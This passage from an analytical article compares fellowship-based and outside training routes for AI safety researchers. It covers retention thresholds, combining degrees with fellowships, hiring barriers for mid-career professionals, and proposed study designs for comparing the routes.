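Outside training comes out ahead if more than about 55 per cent of the people who take it end up in the field. As in the earlier PhD calculation, the last row assumes a constant risk of 0.1 a year that human research will stop mattering, and that students produce 0.4 units a year. It also assumes that people who train in-house work at full output from the start. Under these assumptions, the threshold rises to about 73 per cent.

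The pooled survey estimate that 77 per cent of people stay for five years would put outside training well ahead in the first two cases, while Savoie's figure of about half would put it slightly behind. Neither figure measures *r*<sub>out</sub>, because both include people who trained inside EA, and someone can stay in the community without getting a job in the field. But the gap between them shows that nobody knows the retention rate to within 20 percentage points, and whether outside training is ahead depends on that rate.

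The calculation also uses averages, and the result would be very different for a biologist who needs a laboratory than for a programmer who already has a job offer from a safety team. It ignores the value of variety among researchers, too. If 500 people have already trained under similar mentors, the next person may be more useful with different training, even if their research is no better by the usual standards.

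### Combining fellowships and degrees

Many people train in both systems. In the 2024 survey, 20 per cent of MATS alumni had a PhD and another 40 per cent had a master's. One of the alumni was back at Imperial College London, trying to turn an idea from MATS into a PhD project, and another was continuing research from MATS as a new graduate student at Oxford.

Some people take degrees and also do several fellowships. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists Jazon Szabo, who has a PhD in AI alignment from King's College London and had completed two technical fellowships before ERA's. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* includes Severin Field, who took a master's in computer science at the University of Louisville, worked as an engineer at Intel and completed MATS before moving into policy. In Clay's data, 139 of 647 people, or 21.5 per cent, had done more than one fellowship.

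A short fellowship before a PhD could give students friends in the field and a sense of which problems matter for safety, which universities teach badly. In the invented comparison, suppose the fellowship uses a quarter of the mentor time that in-house training does, so the time saved is worth 0.15. If the fellowship also raises the share of PhD students who end up in the field from 50 to 60 per cent, the total rises from 0.75 to 0.81, just above the 0.80 for in-house training.

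A third or fourth fellowship is harder to justify as a benefit to the field. It may help the fellow, who gets another mentor and reference, but it takes a place that a beginner could have had. People changing subject, as Field did, are an exception because they may have as much to learn as a beginner.

Combining a PhD with other work can cause friction. One MATS fellow said that leaving a PhD for a while to do unrelated work had slightly affected their relationship with their supervisor. Another planned to pause a PhD indefinitely to join Anthropic. The field would get that researcher's work sooner, but the researcher would miss the training that the rest of the PhD would have provided.

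### People who arrive in mid-career

Someone with 15 years in government or industry has already been trained outside the field, at no cost to it. They are also much closer than a new graduate to the senior people employers say they want. But interviews in 2026 with 18 experienced professionals trying to move into AI safety, and with seven people who ran organisations or worked on recruitment, suggested that many such professionals were finding it very hard to get in.

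The professionals had worked for an average of 15 years, in fields such as technology, law, healthcare and policy. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families, and most had spent hundreds of hours on courses, conferences and applications. One applicant for a job managing a small team went through eight stages over eight months, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. Another struggled to get into the field despite offering to work for free.

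Several candidates thought employers couldn't interpret their experience, and nine said they didn't know what employers were looking for. Three organisations admitted difficulty with credentials from outside the field. Five people involved in hiring described questions that were meant to assess candidates' values but tested their familiarity with the community, such as which events they had attended. A public-health worker with more than 20 years' experience said several people had told her that former government staff were too rigid for AI safety. She replied that public health was mostly about making quick decisions with too little information.

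Employers had reasons for caution. One received 670 applications for one post. Some applicants had used AI to tailor their CVs so closely to the advertisement that they couldn't discuss the experience listed when a recruiter called. One organisation found that people with impressive records in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. The interviews can't show how common any of this is, because most of the professionals came forward after reading an earlier article on the subject, and those with a bad experience had more reason to do so.

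Żurek says employers have to choose between juniors who share their aims and experienced people who don't. She thinks this choice is especially awkward in operations, where a good head of operations might allow an organisation to hire several more researchers. Organisations such as Successif and High Impact Professionals advise experienced people on changing careers, but she knows of no large-scale equivalent to the university groups that help students.

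Employers therefore partly determine whether outside training works. Suppose 75 per cent of people who trained outside want to return to the field, but employers wrongly turn away a third of them. Only 50 per cent of those who trained outside then get in, and in the invented comparison outside training falls from well ahead of in-house training to slightly behind it, though nobody's values have changed. An employer who learned to recognise outside experience would raise *r*<sub>out</sub> without training anyone.

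### Whether anyone has compared the routes

In 2021, Aird suggested comparing people who had taken different routes, and he knew of at least one attempt to do roughly that. Five years later, no adequate comparison of in-house and outside training seems to have been published. The closest study Thomas-Walters could find was a 2024 survey by Fodor and Tidmarsh, which compared people who had been to an EA conference with people who hadn't.

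She proposes counting how many applicants just above and just below the fellowships' cut-offs work full-time on AI safety 18 months later. Most of this information is on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings, so the count wouldn't depend on survey responses. She would combine several programmes because single ones are too small. The programmes would need applicants' consent, or another legal basis, to use their data this way.

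Some readers wanted a randomised trial, with a programme choosing by lottery among its best applicants. Kidd objected that MATS can't make volunteer mentors work with people they haven't chosen, and that, with perhaps only a few years until AGI, weakening even one round could do real harm. Thomas-Walters answered that her design avoids both problems because it uses decisions that programmes have already made. By then MATS was working on an updated analysis of its effects. ML4Good published its own assessment in response to her post and said it would try to follow up rejected applicants from its next round.

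Even a good version of her study would answer a slightly different question from Aird's. It would compare people accepted to a fellowship with those rejected, who would include PhD students, engineers and some people accepted to another fellowship. The 18-month limit would also put universities at a disadvantage, since a PhD student who plans to work on safety would still have several years of study left. To compare the routes fairly, researchers would have to sort rejected applicants by what they did next and follow everyone for perhaps ten years.

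They would also need a lot of people. In the invented comparison, the better choice changes when *r*<sub>out</sub> moves from 0.5 to 0.6, so a study would have to measure it to within about five percentage points. That takes nearly 400 people who trained outside and a similar group who trained in-house. Clay's records would be enough for the in-house group. Nobody has collected records for the outside group, partly because people who left for a university or a company and never came back are the hardest to find.
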